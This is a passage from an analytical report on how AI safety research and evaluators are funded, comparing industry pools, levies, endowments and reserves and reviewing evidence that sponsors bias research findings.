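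That makes the fund's structure more like the tobacco council's, though there is no sign that it has behaved like the council. Its second round funded 11 of more than 100 applicants, and several of the winners are looking for dangers in AI systems. But the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. If the Forum decides which bottlenecks are urgent, the companies' association will be setting the research agenda.

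The fund also exposes a gap in evaluators' funding rules. Apollo Research accepts no grants from companies it evaluates, but it received one from this fund, to which OpenAI and Anthropic contributed. That seems defensible if an independent administrator chose the grantees, but much less so if the companies' own association did.

| Pool | Who pays | Who runs it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
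| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers | Independent board and two committees | Since 1980, with renewals every five years |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies | The companies, with a scientific board | 1954 to the late 1990s |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and donors | AISI, with expert advisers | One round so far |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and four donors | Meridian Institute, then the companies' association | Two rounds, with some money left |

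Pools can also be slow to award funding. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025. HEI issued a call for proposals on particle pollution in autumn 2024, with decisions due by June 2025. AI companies may release several models in that time. A pool could avoid the delay by hiring evaluators in advance and assigning them to models as they appear. Without that arrangement, a pool suits long research projects better than pre-release tests.

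Policy institutes would fit less easily into a pool like HEI's. HEI takes no policy positions, which helps it keep sponsors with opposing interests. GovAI and similar institutes exist partly to recommend policies, and a company might well stop contributing to a pool that funded recommendations against the company's interests.

### Why voluntary pools shrink

Companies in a voluntary pool have the same reason as other funders to wait for someone else to pay. Suppose every $10 million of research is worth $4 million to each of five companies because it prevents accidents that would damage the whole industry. If all five contribute $10 million, each gets $20 million of benefit and is $10 million better off. But if one company keeps its money while the other four pay, it gets $16 million of benefit and spends nothing. Each company does better by staying out, whatever the others do. If all five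 reason this way, the pool is empty and each misses out on the $10 million gain.

Companies do contribute, partly for the good publicity, which comes mostly when they announce a gift. OpenAI and Microsoft's support for the Alignment Project was part of the news from an international AI summit, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A third or fourth renewal would attract much less attention. The two AI pools' short histories don't prove that companies are holding back, but neither pool has a public commitment to regular payments.

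The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has avoided most of this problem. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 24 vehicle and engine makers among HEI's funders. HEI's 2025 annual report names 19, leaving out Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and PACCAR, which are all listed on its web page *HEI Sponsors*. A few companies may have dropped out, or the web page may be old. Either way, most of the industry still pays after more than 40 years. One likely reason is that the 1977 law made vehicle makers responsible for testing their emissions, which gave them a use for joint research. AI companies have had no comparable pressure to keep paying into a pool.

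### Replacing gifts with a levy

A compulsory levy solves this problem among companies, as taxation does among taxpayers. A useful precedent is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes the financial reporting rules for US companies. Before 2002 it relied on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms, and on income from selling its publications.

Voluntary contributors may expect something in return. In 2001 Enron considered giving $500,000 over five years to the body that sets international accounting standards. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, asked whether such a gift would bring access to the people in charge.

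After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the accounting support fee. The standards board's parent foundation works out how much it needs each year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, reviews the fee. All listed companies except the smallest must then pay in proportion to their market value, even if they oppose a new standard.

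An AI levy could raise a lot of money at a low rate. A 0.3% levy on companies with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $300 million a year. In spring 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $24 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $30 billion. Raising $300 million from those two companies would have required a rate of just under 0.6%, and the required rate falls as revenue grows. At GovAI's cost per post, $300 million would pay for 1,000 people. It is also about eight times the size of the Alignment Project, and the levy would raise that amount every year.

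What the levy is based on matters more than its rate. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. If the levy covered all revenue, Alphabet would pay nearly nine-tenths of the $300 million. If it covered only revenue from AI, Alphabet would have to decide how much of its search advertising revenue to attribute to AI. Market value, the basis of the accounting fee, is easy to measure for listed companies but not for private ones.

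Most proposals for AI levies are meant to fund things other than safety research. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" that might take 3% of AI companies' revenue, so that people who lose their jobs to AI could share in the gains. A levy at a tenth of that rate, 0.3%, would raise $300 million from revenue of $100 billion. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, comes closer to a safety levy because it makes large AI developers cover the costs of a state office that will oversee them, but funding outside researchers would require a further step.

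The main objection to a levy is that it gives the industry a permanent reason to lobby over the rate. Halving a $300 million levy would save the companies $150 million a year, so they could spend tens of millions on lobbyists and still save money. The European Union has met similar resistance to the fee it charges large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, which is capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the way the European Commission had calculated the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled for them on procedural grounds. The cap also exempts platforms that make no profit, so an AI levy with the same rule could collect nothing from a company that earned billions in revenue but made a loss.

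A legislature can also try to abolish the body that a levy funds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a second fee to fund a new regulator of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate's budget rules kept the measure out of the final law.

Even so, companies lobbying for a lower levy are less dangerous to an evaluator than a client who can leave. A lower rate reduces the whole fund, so it is a poor way to punish an evaluator for one critical report, and companies have to campaign for it in public or at least persuade legislators. The law could make this harder by tying the levy to an approved budget, as the accounting fee does, and by fixing the formula for ten years, the period for which British law protects ARIA. A later legislature could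 still repeal the law.

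## Giving organisations an endowment

An endowment gives an organisation income that does not depend on a law staying in force, as a levy does, or on renewal, as a grant does. Companies, donors and ministers cannot punish it for a harsh report by withholding money, and its researchers can start work that may take a decade. The main obstacle is the large sum needed to set up the endowment.

### How much capital an organisation needs

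A perpetual endowment needs capital equal to the organisation's yearly budget divided by its spending rate, which is the share of the capital it spends each year. At a rate of 4%, a budget of $20 million needs $500 million, and GovAI's 2025 spending of $11.9 million would need almost $300 million.

The 4% figure assumes that investments earn 6% a year and costs rise by 2%, so the organisation can spend the difference while its capital grows as fast as its costs. But costs in AI safety may rise much faster, because AI companies keep bidding up salaries. If costs rose by 8% a year and returns stayed at 6%, no endowment of any size could cover them forever.

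A spend-down fund can allow for fast growth because the organisation plans to use up the capital over a fixed number of years. The sum it needs at the start is:

Capital = B × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T] / (r − g)

Here B is the first year's budget, g is the budget's yearly growth, r is the yearly return on the investments and T is the number of years. The formula is for costs paid at the end of each year. If g equals r, the formula would involve dividing by zero, and the answer is B × T / (1 + r) instead.

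Suppose B is $20 million, g is 8%, r is 6% and T is ten years. Then (1.08/1.06)^10 is about 1.2055. Subtracting that from one gives −0.2055, and dividing by −0.02 gives about 10.28. Multiplying by $20 million gives about $206 million.

That is about two-fifths of the cost of the perpetual endowment, and Resolution's $160 million grant would cover most of it. Over the ten years, the fund would pay out $290 million and the organisation's yearly budget would double to $40 million. The money would then run out when the organisation was at its largest. A 20-year fund on the same assumptions would cost $453 million.

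### Spending after a market fall

An organisation that always spends 4% of its current capital each year has to cut its budget by 30% when its investments fall by 30%. If it started with $500 million, its annual budget would drop from $20 million to $14 million. At GovAI's cost of roughly $300,000 per post, that $6 million cut would equal about 20 jobs.

A smoothing rule spreads the cut over several years by blending last year's spending with a share of current capital. Yale University has used a version that gives last year's spending an 80% weight. Under that version, after the same 30% fall, the organisation would spend 80% of $20 million plus 20% of $14 million, which is $18.8 million. It would lose four posts in the first year instead of 20. If the capital stayed at $350 million, spending would fall to $17.8 million in the second year and $16 million in the fifth, slowly enough for the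 organisation to shrink mostly by not replacing people who leave.

The drawback is that the organisation spends a larger share of its capital when it has less. In the first year after the fall, it spends $18.8 million, which is 5.4% of its remaining capital. If the market doesn't recover, the organisation will have less left than if it had cut spending immediately.

### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

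The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on AI risk, comes closest to being an endowed AI safety organisation. In 2021 it received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI's assets rose from $2.4 million in 2020 to $537 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*.

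According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Buterin's gift was unconditional, part of it serves as an endowment, and he has no formal or informal role in decisions. FLI accepts no money from governments or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. It can easily do without this money. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, more than half of it on grants to other charities, and did little fundraising.

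The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps little of the capital in its own accounts. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* records that FLI gave $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that the foundation provided $45.2 million of FLI's $45.4 million revenue, and that FLI's own net assets would cover only about a month's spending.

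FLI is in little danger of losing its income over a report that its main funder, Lightcone, dislikes. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board, and Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* names FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as Lightcone's leader. The measure of funding concentration used for Epoch AI doesn't account for these ties, so it makes FLI look almost completely dependent on one funder.

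This arrangement gives FLI a lot of freedom. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That would have been risky for a group that relied on donations from AI companies' staff, though FLI might have done it even without Buterin's money.

The overlap also leaves few outsiders able to question how FLI spends its money. FLI paid about $804,000 in salary costs and consulting fees to members of its board in 2025. It disclosed the payments in its audited accounts, and nothing suggests they were improper, but it didn't have to justify them to an outside funder.

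The money may not last either. Lightcone's 2022 filing, summarised by Siviq, shows assets of $147.7 million, which would cover grants of $45 million a year for just over three years without returns or new money. Unless Lightcone has received much more since, this part of the gift is in effect a spend-down fund.

### Meta's trust for its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board, much as an AI company might pay an evaluator to judge it, but the money passes through a trust.

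Facebook (now Meta) announced $130 million for the trust, enough for about six years, in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). In 2022 it promised another $150 million over three years, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). It added $30 million in 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. Meta can't take any of this money back, and the trustees may spend it only on the trust's purpose.

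The version of the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) describes a trust meant to last for ever, but Meta never gave it enough money for that. The first $130 million allowed spending of about $22 million a year. Sustaining that indefinitely at a 4% spending rate would take roughly $540 million. Even if the trust had received all $310 million at the start, it could have spent only $12.4 million a year at that rate. The trustees therefore have to ask for more, and Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion".

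Meta also has considerable power over the trustees. It appoints them and chooses their chair, and their investment plan requires its consent. After a first term of two years, trustees serve three-year terms. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the first twelve months or the last six months of a renewed term, which is half the time in total. Trustees earn at least $200,000 a year, which they would lose if they had to resign.

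In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, welcomed a further payment that secured the board's operations through 2028. But in April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta might stop paying after that. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and staff expected another round of redundancies. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases.

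Platformer's sources pointed to changing priorities and the cost of building AI infrastructure as reasons for these cuts, and Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) described them as part of a wider retreat from content moderation at Meta. They don't look like revenge for a particular ruling. The board was still criticising Meta in October 2026, when it objected to the removal of posts linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump and to Brazil's election, according to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*.

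The trust has therefore protected the board's conclusions fairly well, but it has done badly at protecting the board's size and future. An AI company could set up a similar trust for an evaluator, but the evaluator would be safer if the company paid the full sum at the start and gave up its power to choose trustees.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, relies on another organisation's endowment. The Nuffield Foundation, an endowed British charity, set it up in 2018. The foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* gives the initial funding as £5 million over five years. Nuffield supplied that money, although the institute's first partners included techUK, a trade association for technology companies.

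The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* presents the Nuffield Foundation's support as a source of independence from government, universities and industry. This seems right, because Nuffield's income doesn't depend on an annual vote in Parliament or on fees from AI companies, so it can give the institute some protection from government and industry. Nuffield kept funding the institute after the first five years, and the Nuffield Foundation (2024) praised the institute's contribution to the European Union's AI Act.

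The institute has much less protection from Nuffield itself. Nuffield appointed Wendy Hall as the institute's chair in 2020 after an open recruitment process, according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020). Nuffield could also change its priorities, as Good Ventures did.

Nuffield had a good reason not to provide an endowment instead, because one that paid out £1 million a year at 4% would have cost £25 million. The Nuffield Foundation (2022) reported committing just over that amount to all its strategic projects in five years, including a second new research body and six large grants.

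### Objections to endowments

Donors who think the next few years will matter most have little reason to fund a perpetual endowment. The $500 million endowment described above would spend only about $219 million in its first ten years and would then still hold about $610 million. In her interview with Stanford PACS, Cari Tuna said she regretted being slow to fund work on lead poisoning, because children can't get those years back. She said that she and Moskovitz try to spend their fortune faster, and that AI's risks had also come to feel urgent to her.

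A ten-year spend-down fund avoids much of this objection because all the money goes into work within the decade. Grantmakers, who are scarce, would also not have to assess the same organisation every two years. But $206 million is about half of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025, and a funder would have to be very confident in one organisation to give it that much.

An endowed institute can keep studying a question that no longer matters, or keep mediocre staff, because it never has to persuade anyone to renew its funding. Azoulay and colleagues' study of biologists doesn't prove that endowments are better, because those scientists still faced reviews. A donor could require a similar review, held in public every five years by outsiders who can replace the board but have no power over individual findings. The founding documents could also name organisations to receive the capital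 if the institute fails.

A founding donor may stay on the board after giving the money. Buterin took no seat at FLI, but Jaan Tallinn, an earlier donor, has been one of its directors since it began. FLI says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four directors, but his early investment in Anthropic ties him to a company whose money FLI refuses. The simplest remedy is to let a donor choose the first board but give them no say in later appointments. The board would then choose its own successors, which makes the outside reviews more important.

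An organisation whose endowment is invested in AI companies has the same conflict of interest as an evaluator that keeps donated shares. A $500 million endowment with a fifth of its money in AI companies would own $100 million of their shares, worth five years of the organisation's budget. An ordinary fund that tracks the stock market would hold many of these shares without anyone deciding to buy them.

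Some investors would hold AI shares on purpose, because the shares might rise when faster AI progress made safety work more urgent. That is a reasonable strategy for a donor, but it would give an evaluator a conflict of interest that could make the public doubt its reports. The evaluator could avoid this by excluding AI companies from its portfolio or holding mostly bonds. If bonds earned 4% instead of 6%, the ten-year fund would need $229 million, which is $23 million more.

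### A two-year reserve

An organisation can get some of the same protection much more cheaply by keeping two years' spending in reserve. The table compares the costs for an organisation with a budget of $20 million.

| Arrangement | Capital needed | How long it could pay for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year reserve | $40 million | Two years, if the budget stays flat |
| Spend-down fund | $206 million | Ten years, with 8% growth a year |
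| Perpetual endowment | $500 million | Indefinitely, if costs rise by 2% a year and returns are 6% |

The reserve would last longer than two years if the organisation lost only some of its income. If a funder that provided 60% of the budget left, the organisation would be short of $12 million a year, and the $40 million reserve would cover the gap for 40 months. That is probably enough time to find new donors, or at least to shrink in an orderly way. For the price of one perpetual endowment, donors could give such reserves to 12 organisations.

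A reserve offers less protection against self-censorship than an endowment. The organisation can afford to lose one funder over a report, but its staff know they will eventually need someone's approval. Donors may also see a full reserve as a reason to give to someone needier. A funder can prevent this by paying for the reserve separately and promising not to reduce later grants because of it. The organisation should also make sure that the funder can't demand unspent money back. Otherwise, it could lose the reserve in a dispute with the funder, which is when it would need the money.

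## Does the source of money change what researchers find?

An endowment or a reserve is worth its cost only if funders affect research. *Sponsorship bias* is the tendency of research to favour the interests of whoever paid for it. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, especially medicine, and concerns funding from companies rather than from donors or governments.

Money could bias research through selection, where funders choose researchers who already agree with them; steering, where funders influence which questions researchers ask; or alteration, where researchers carry out or describe their work differently because of who is paying. A contract that guarantees the right to publish gives some protection against alteration, but it doesn't prevent selection, such as a company hiring only evaluators it expects to be lenient.

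A company's choice of whom to fund can bias a whole field even if every researcher in it is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Suppose ten evaluators use a demanding test that finds a dangerous ability in 60% of models, and ten others use a milder test that finds it in 20%. If each evaluator publishes one report, 8 of the 20 reports (40%) contain a warning. If a company then funds the second group so that each of its members publishes three reports, 12 of the 40 reports (30%) contain a warning, although neither group has changed its test.

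### Drug and device trials

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed it in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical research. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors.

Manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). If 50 out of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of every 100 manufacturers' studies would. Manufacturers' studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

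Poor methods, as reviewers usually measure them, didn't explain the gap. Manufacturers' studies did as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and more often reported good blinding, which means patients and doctors don't know who is getting which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias probably came in when researchers wrote up their findings.

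Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), but the review rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The reviewers wrote that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but in the journal version, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2018) wrote only that manufacturers' studies have more favourable results.

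The weaker wording is safer, because manufacturers may mostly pay for trials of drugs that did well in earlier tests. Their trials would then have better results than other people's even if nobody was biased.

Different sponsors often fund trials that compare the same two psychiatric drugs. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) used such trials to test whether results change with the sponsor when the drugs stay the same. Her first analysis used 509 published trials, according to ScienceBlog. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

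Three trials are very few, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on that one pair. Oostrom found that unpublished trials were an important part of the explanation, and that registering trials in advance may remove the bias. This applies well to AI, because a company that can commission ten private tests and publish the best three can bias the published results without influencing any evaluator.

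A sponsor can also choose a comparison that its product is likely to win. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. An AI company could similarly ask an evaluator to compare its new model only with its own older models.

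Bias may be weaker when a company isn't the only funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. When companies were the only funders, 92% of trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when others also contributed. But joint funders may choose different drugs to test, and doctors may cite successful trials more, so this is weak support for mixed funding.

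Estimates also depend heavily on what researchers count. In nutrition, industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings, according to *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, cite a 2007 analysis in which studies with only industry funding were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The two figures measure different things, because a positive finding isn't necessarily favourable to the sponsor.

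We can't simply apply the 27% figure to AI, because drug companies want trials to show that a product works, while an AI company usually wants a safety evaluator to find no dangerous ability. The most relevant part of the Cochrane review compares studies' findings on harms, but it is also the least certain. Only four papers covered that comparison, and the result was compatible with a large bias towards the sponsor, no bias or a bias the other way.

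### Reviews of passive smoking

An evaluator who reviews a company's safety case has to judge evidence that someone else produced. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero studied a similar task in 1998 by collecting 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health and checking whether the authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. When Barnes and Bero accounted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, they found that ties to the industry were the only factor that predicted its conclusion.

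This is an enormous difference, given that the authors could all read the same research. But the study can't show whether tobacco money changed scientists' conclusions or went to scientists who already doubted the danger. Tobacco companies may have sought out such scientists, as their lawyers did when they chose the Council for Tobacco Research's special projects. The industry was also running a long campaign to deny the harm, so we should treat the result as an extreme case rather than a forecast for AI.

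### Experts who thought they were working for one side

To test whether working for one side is enough to change what experts find, researchers have to assign the sides at random. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

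The experts used two standard scales to score how dangerous each offender was. Frontline reported that those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the average prosecution expert would have scored an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts did.

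The experiment is good evidence that professionals can favour a client without meaning to. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so selection can't explain the result. The experts also had the same files and scales, so neither side could influence the question.

AI evaluators may not lean as far. An expert in a court case may feel that their job is to help one side, whereas an AI evaluator has promised to be neutral. On the other hand, the forensic experts had little to lose by disappointing a client they would never work for again, while an evaluator who hopes for another contract has more to lose.

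### When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then made the same change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to study what happens when the payer changes.

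"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged bond issuers throughout this period, while S&P charged investors until 1974, when it switched to charging issuers too. Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't explain why S&P caught up.

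S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating.

That last result makes the study more convincing, because if S&P had only changed its methods in 1974, it would probably have raised other ratings too. Still, the study covers one switch by one agency half a century ago. It also doesn't show which agency was right, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid.

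CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research suggesting that investors' preferences can also bias credit ratings when investors pay for them, though scrutiny by a company's more sophisticated investors reduces the effect. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias rather than remove it.

Among studies of real contracts, the bond study is probably the closest to AI evaluation. A few agencies rated the companies that paid them, depended on a reputation for accuracy, and had to use judgement. If AI evaluation is similar, we should expect fees to shift borderline results slightly rather than lead evaluators to invent results. A small shift could matter a lot when a model is close to a company's warning threshold.

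### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that may cause heavy pollution have to hire auditors to measure it. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to both the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

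Their sample contained 473 factories. The researchers randomly put about half into the new system and left the others under the old rules. The new system made several changes at once:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than an honest audit cost.
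3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Suspiciously many readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking implausible. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

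Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (15 out of 34 in the second year), and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories reduced it most.

The experiment can't show that a central fund by itself makes auditors honest, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once. The surprise checks may have accounted for most of the effect, or the higher fee may have, since it paid for measurements that auditors had previously skipped. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of each change, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

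They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a factory can still bribe an auditor whom the central fund pays. Checks do less good if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business. To isolate the effect of the payment rule, the researchers would have needed another group of factories where the central fund was the only change.

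The experiment is stronger evidence for a pool that assigns evaluators and checks their work than for one that only pays them. Its numbers probably don't carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors often invented readings, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators do. Pollution also has a true level that a second engineer can measure a few days later. An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability in a model may have missed one, and a second evaluator might miss it too.

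### Which questions get funding

A funder can influence a field without changing any study's results, by funding research on some questions and not others. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies on this from different fields. Nineteen compared the topics that different sponsors paid for, and showed that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which revealed strategies to reshape whole fields to support the companies' legal and political positions. In the other ten, researchers described their experiences.

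Internal documents are the best evidence of funders' intent, but they usually become public only after a leak or a lawsuit, so they probably over-represent the worst cases. Comparisons of research topics cover funding that is more typical, but they can't show what researchers would have studied without it.

According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, an earlier study by Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of the research projects sponsored by the food industry were about lack of exercise, while only 10% were about highly processed food. Each of those projects may have been sound, but someone who read only this research would get a misleading idea of what causes obesity.

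Researchers disagree about whether companies distort research agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several authors who found no significant distortion. It also points out that many studies rely on interviews, in which researchers may overlook outside influences on their own choices. If they do, interviews would understate how much companies steer research.

In AI safety, funders' influence over which questions get studied may matter more than their influence over the findings. A company could fund honest research on how criminals might misuse its models but none on whether the company is moving too fast. Even if every report were accurate, the public would still hear little about the second question.

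### Company money in AI research

In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Their comparison drew attention to the problem, but they didn't test whether the money changed researchers' findings. More recent studies of AI mostly measure how much funding comes from companies and which topics companies publish on.

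*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Technology companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies fund better researchers or provide more computing power. The study didn't examine whether company-funded papers were more favourable to the companies' products.

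*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics of 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on work before a model's release, such as alignment and testing. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice.

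The figure for universities was only 6%, so the result may not mean that a company was avoiding awkward subjects. Academics may neglect these problems because they can't get data on how people use the products. The study also compared employers rather than funders, so it provides little evidence about outside evaluators who take company money.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how much detail AI developers and outsiders gave about social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

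Much of this gap may come from how the researchers collected the outside evaluations. They searched for papers on each topic, and a paper about bias will naturally discuss bias in more detail than a developer's release report, which has to cover many subjects. The score also measures how detailed an evaluation is, not whether its findings were favourable.

Changes within companies are more revealing. Meta, for example, reported thoroughly on bias in its early Llama models but only vaguely in its latest release. One person at a company told the researchers that the environment had become a "touchy subject", and that companies worried about looking bad "just don't report anything". This is evidence about what companies leave out of their own reports. A paid evaluator with the right to publish might include that information.

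*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in leading journals. It found that 49% had an author with recent ties to a social media company through funding, collaboration or employment, but only 20% of the articles disclosed any such tie.

Articles with company ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. That fits the worry that companies prefer research that blames users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the companies changed what scientists studied or supported scientists who already studied users. Public records also miss many ties, so some of the articles counted as independent probably weren't, which could make the difference look smaller than it is.

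Funding's effect on findings can be hard to see because researchers make many reasonable choices. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) give the example of Meta's researchers, who accepted results with a p-value below 0.1 when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. Most researchers require a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.

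In a later study of the 2020 American election by Meta and academics, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less (p = 0.015). The researchers treated the effect as not significant because correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested raised the p-value to 0.076. The effect would have met the threshold for significance used in the well-being study.

Such corrections are good practice, and different teams may have different standards, so this doesn't prove that Meta's interests influenced the choice. But it supports Brundage and colleagues' advice to publish pass marks before testing, because an evaluator who decides only afterwards whether a model that succeeds in 8% of attempts is "dangerous" can easily favour a client without lying.

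### Donors and governments

Research on company funding provides little evidence about the effects of other funders. The Cochrane review put every study without industry sponsorship into one comparison group, whether a charity, a government or a university paid for it. That comparison can't show whether charities bias research towards their own beliefs.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies philanthropic grants as money the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period. It classifies free credits from companies as only partly under the evaluator's control. This is a sensible way to classify contracts, but it is an assumption about donors rather than a finding, since a donor can still decline to renew a grant.

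Donors could bias AI research in the opposite direction from companies. Many of the largest donors to AI safety give because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator who depends on them may gain more from an alarming report than from a reassuring one. The research on investor-paid ratings suggests this bias is a real possibility. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which is weak evidence against it.

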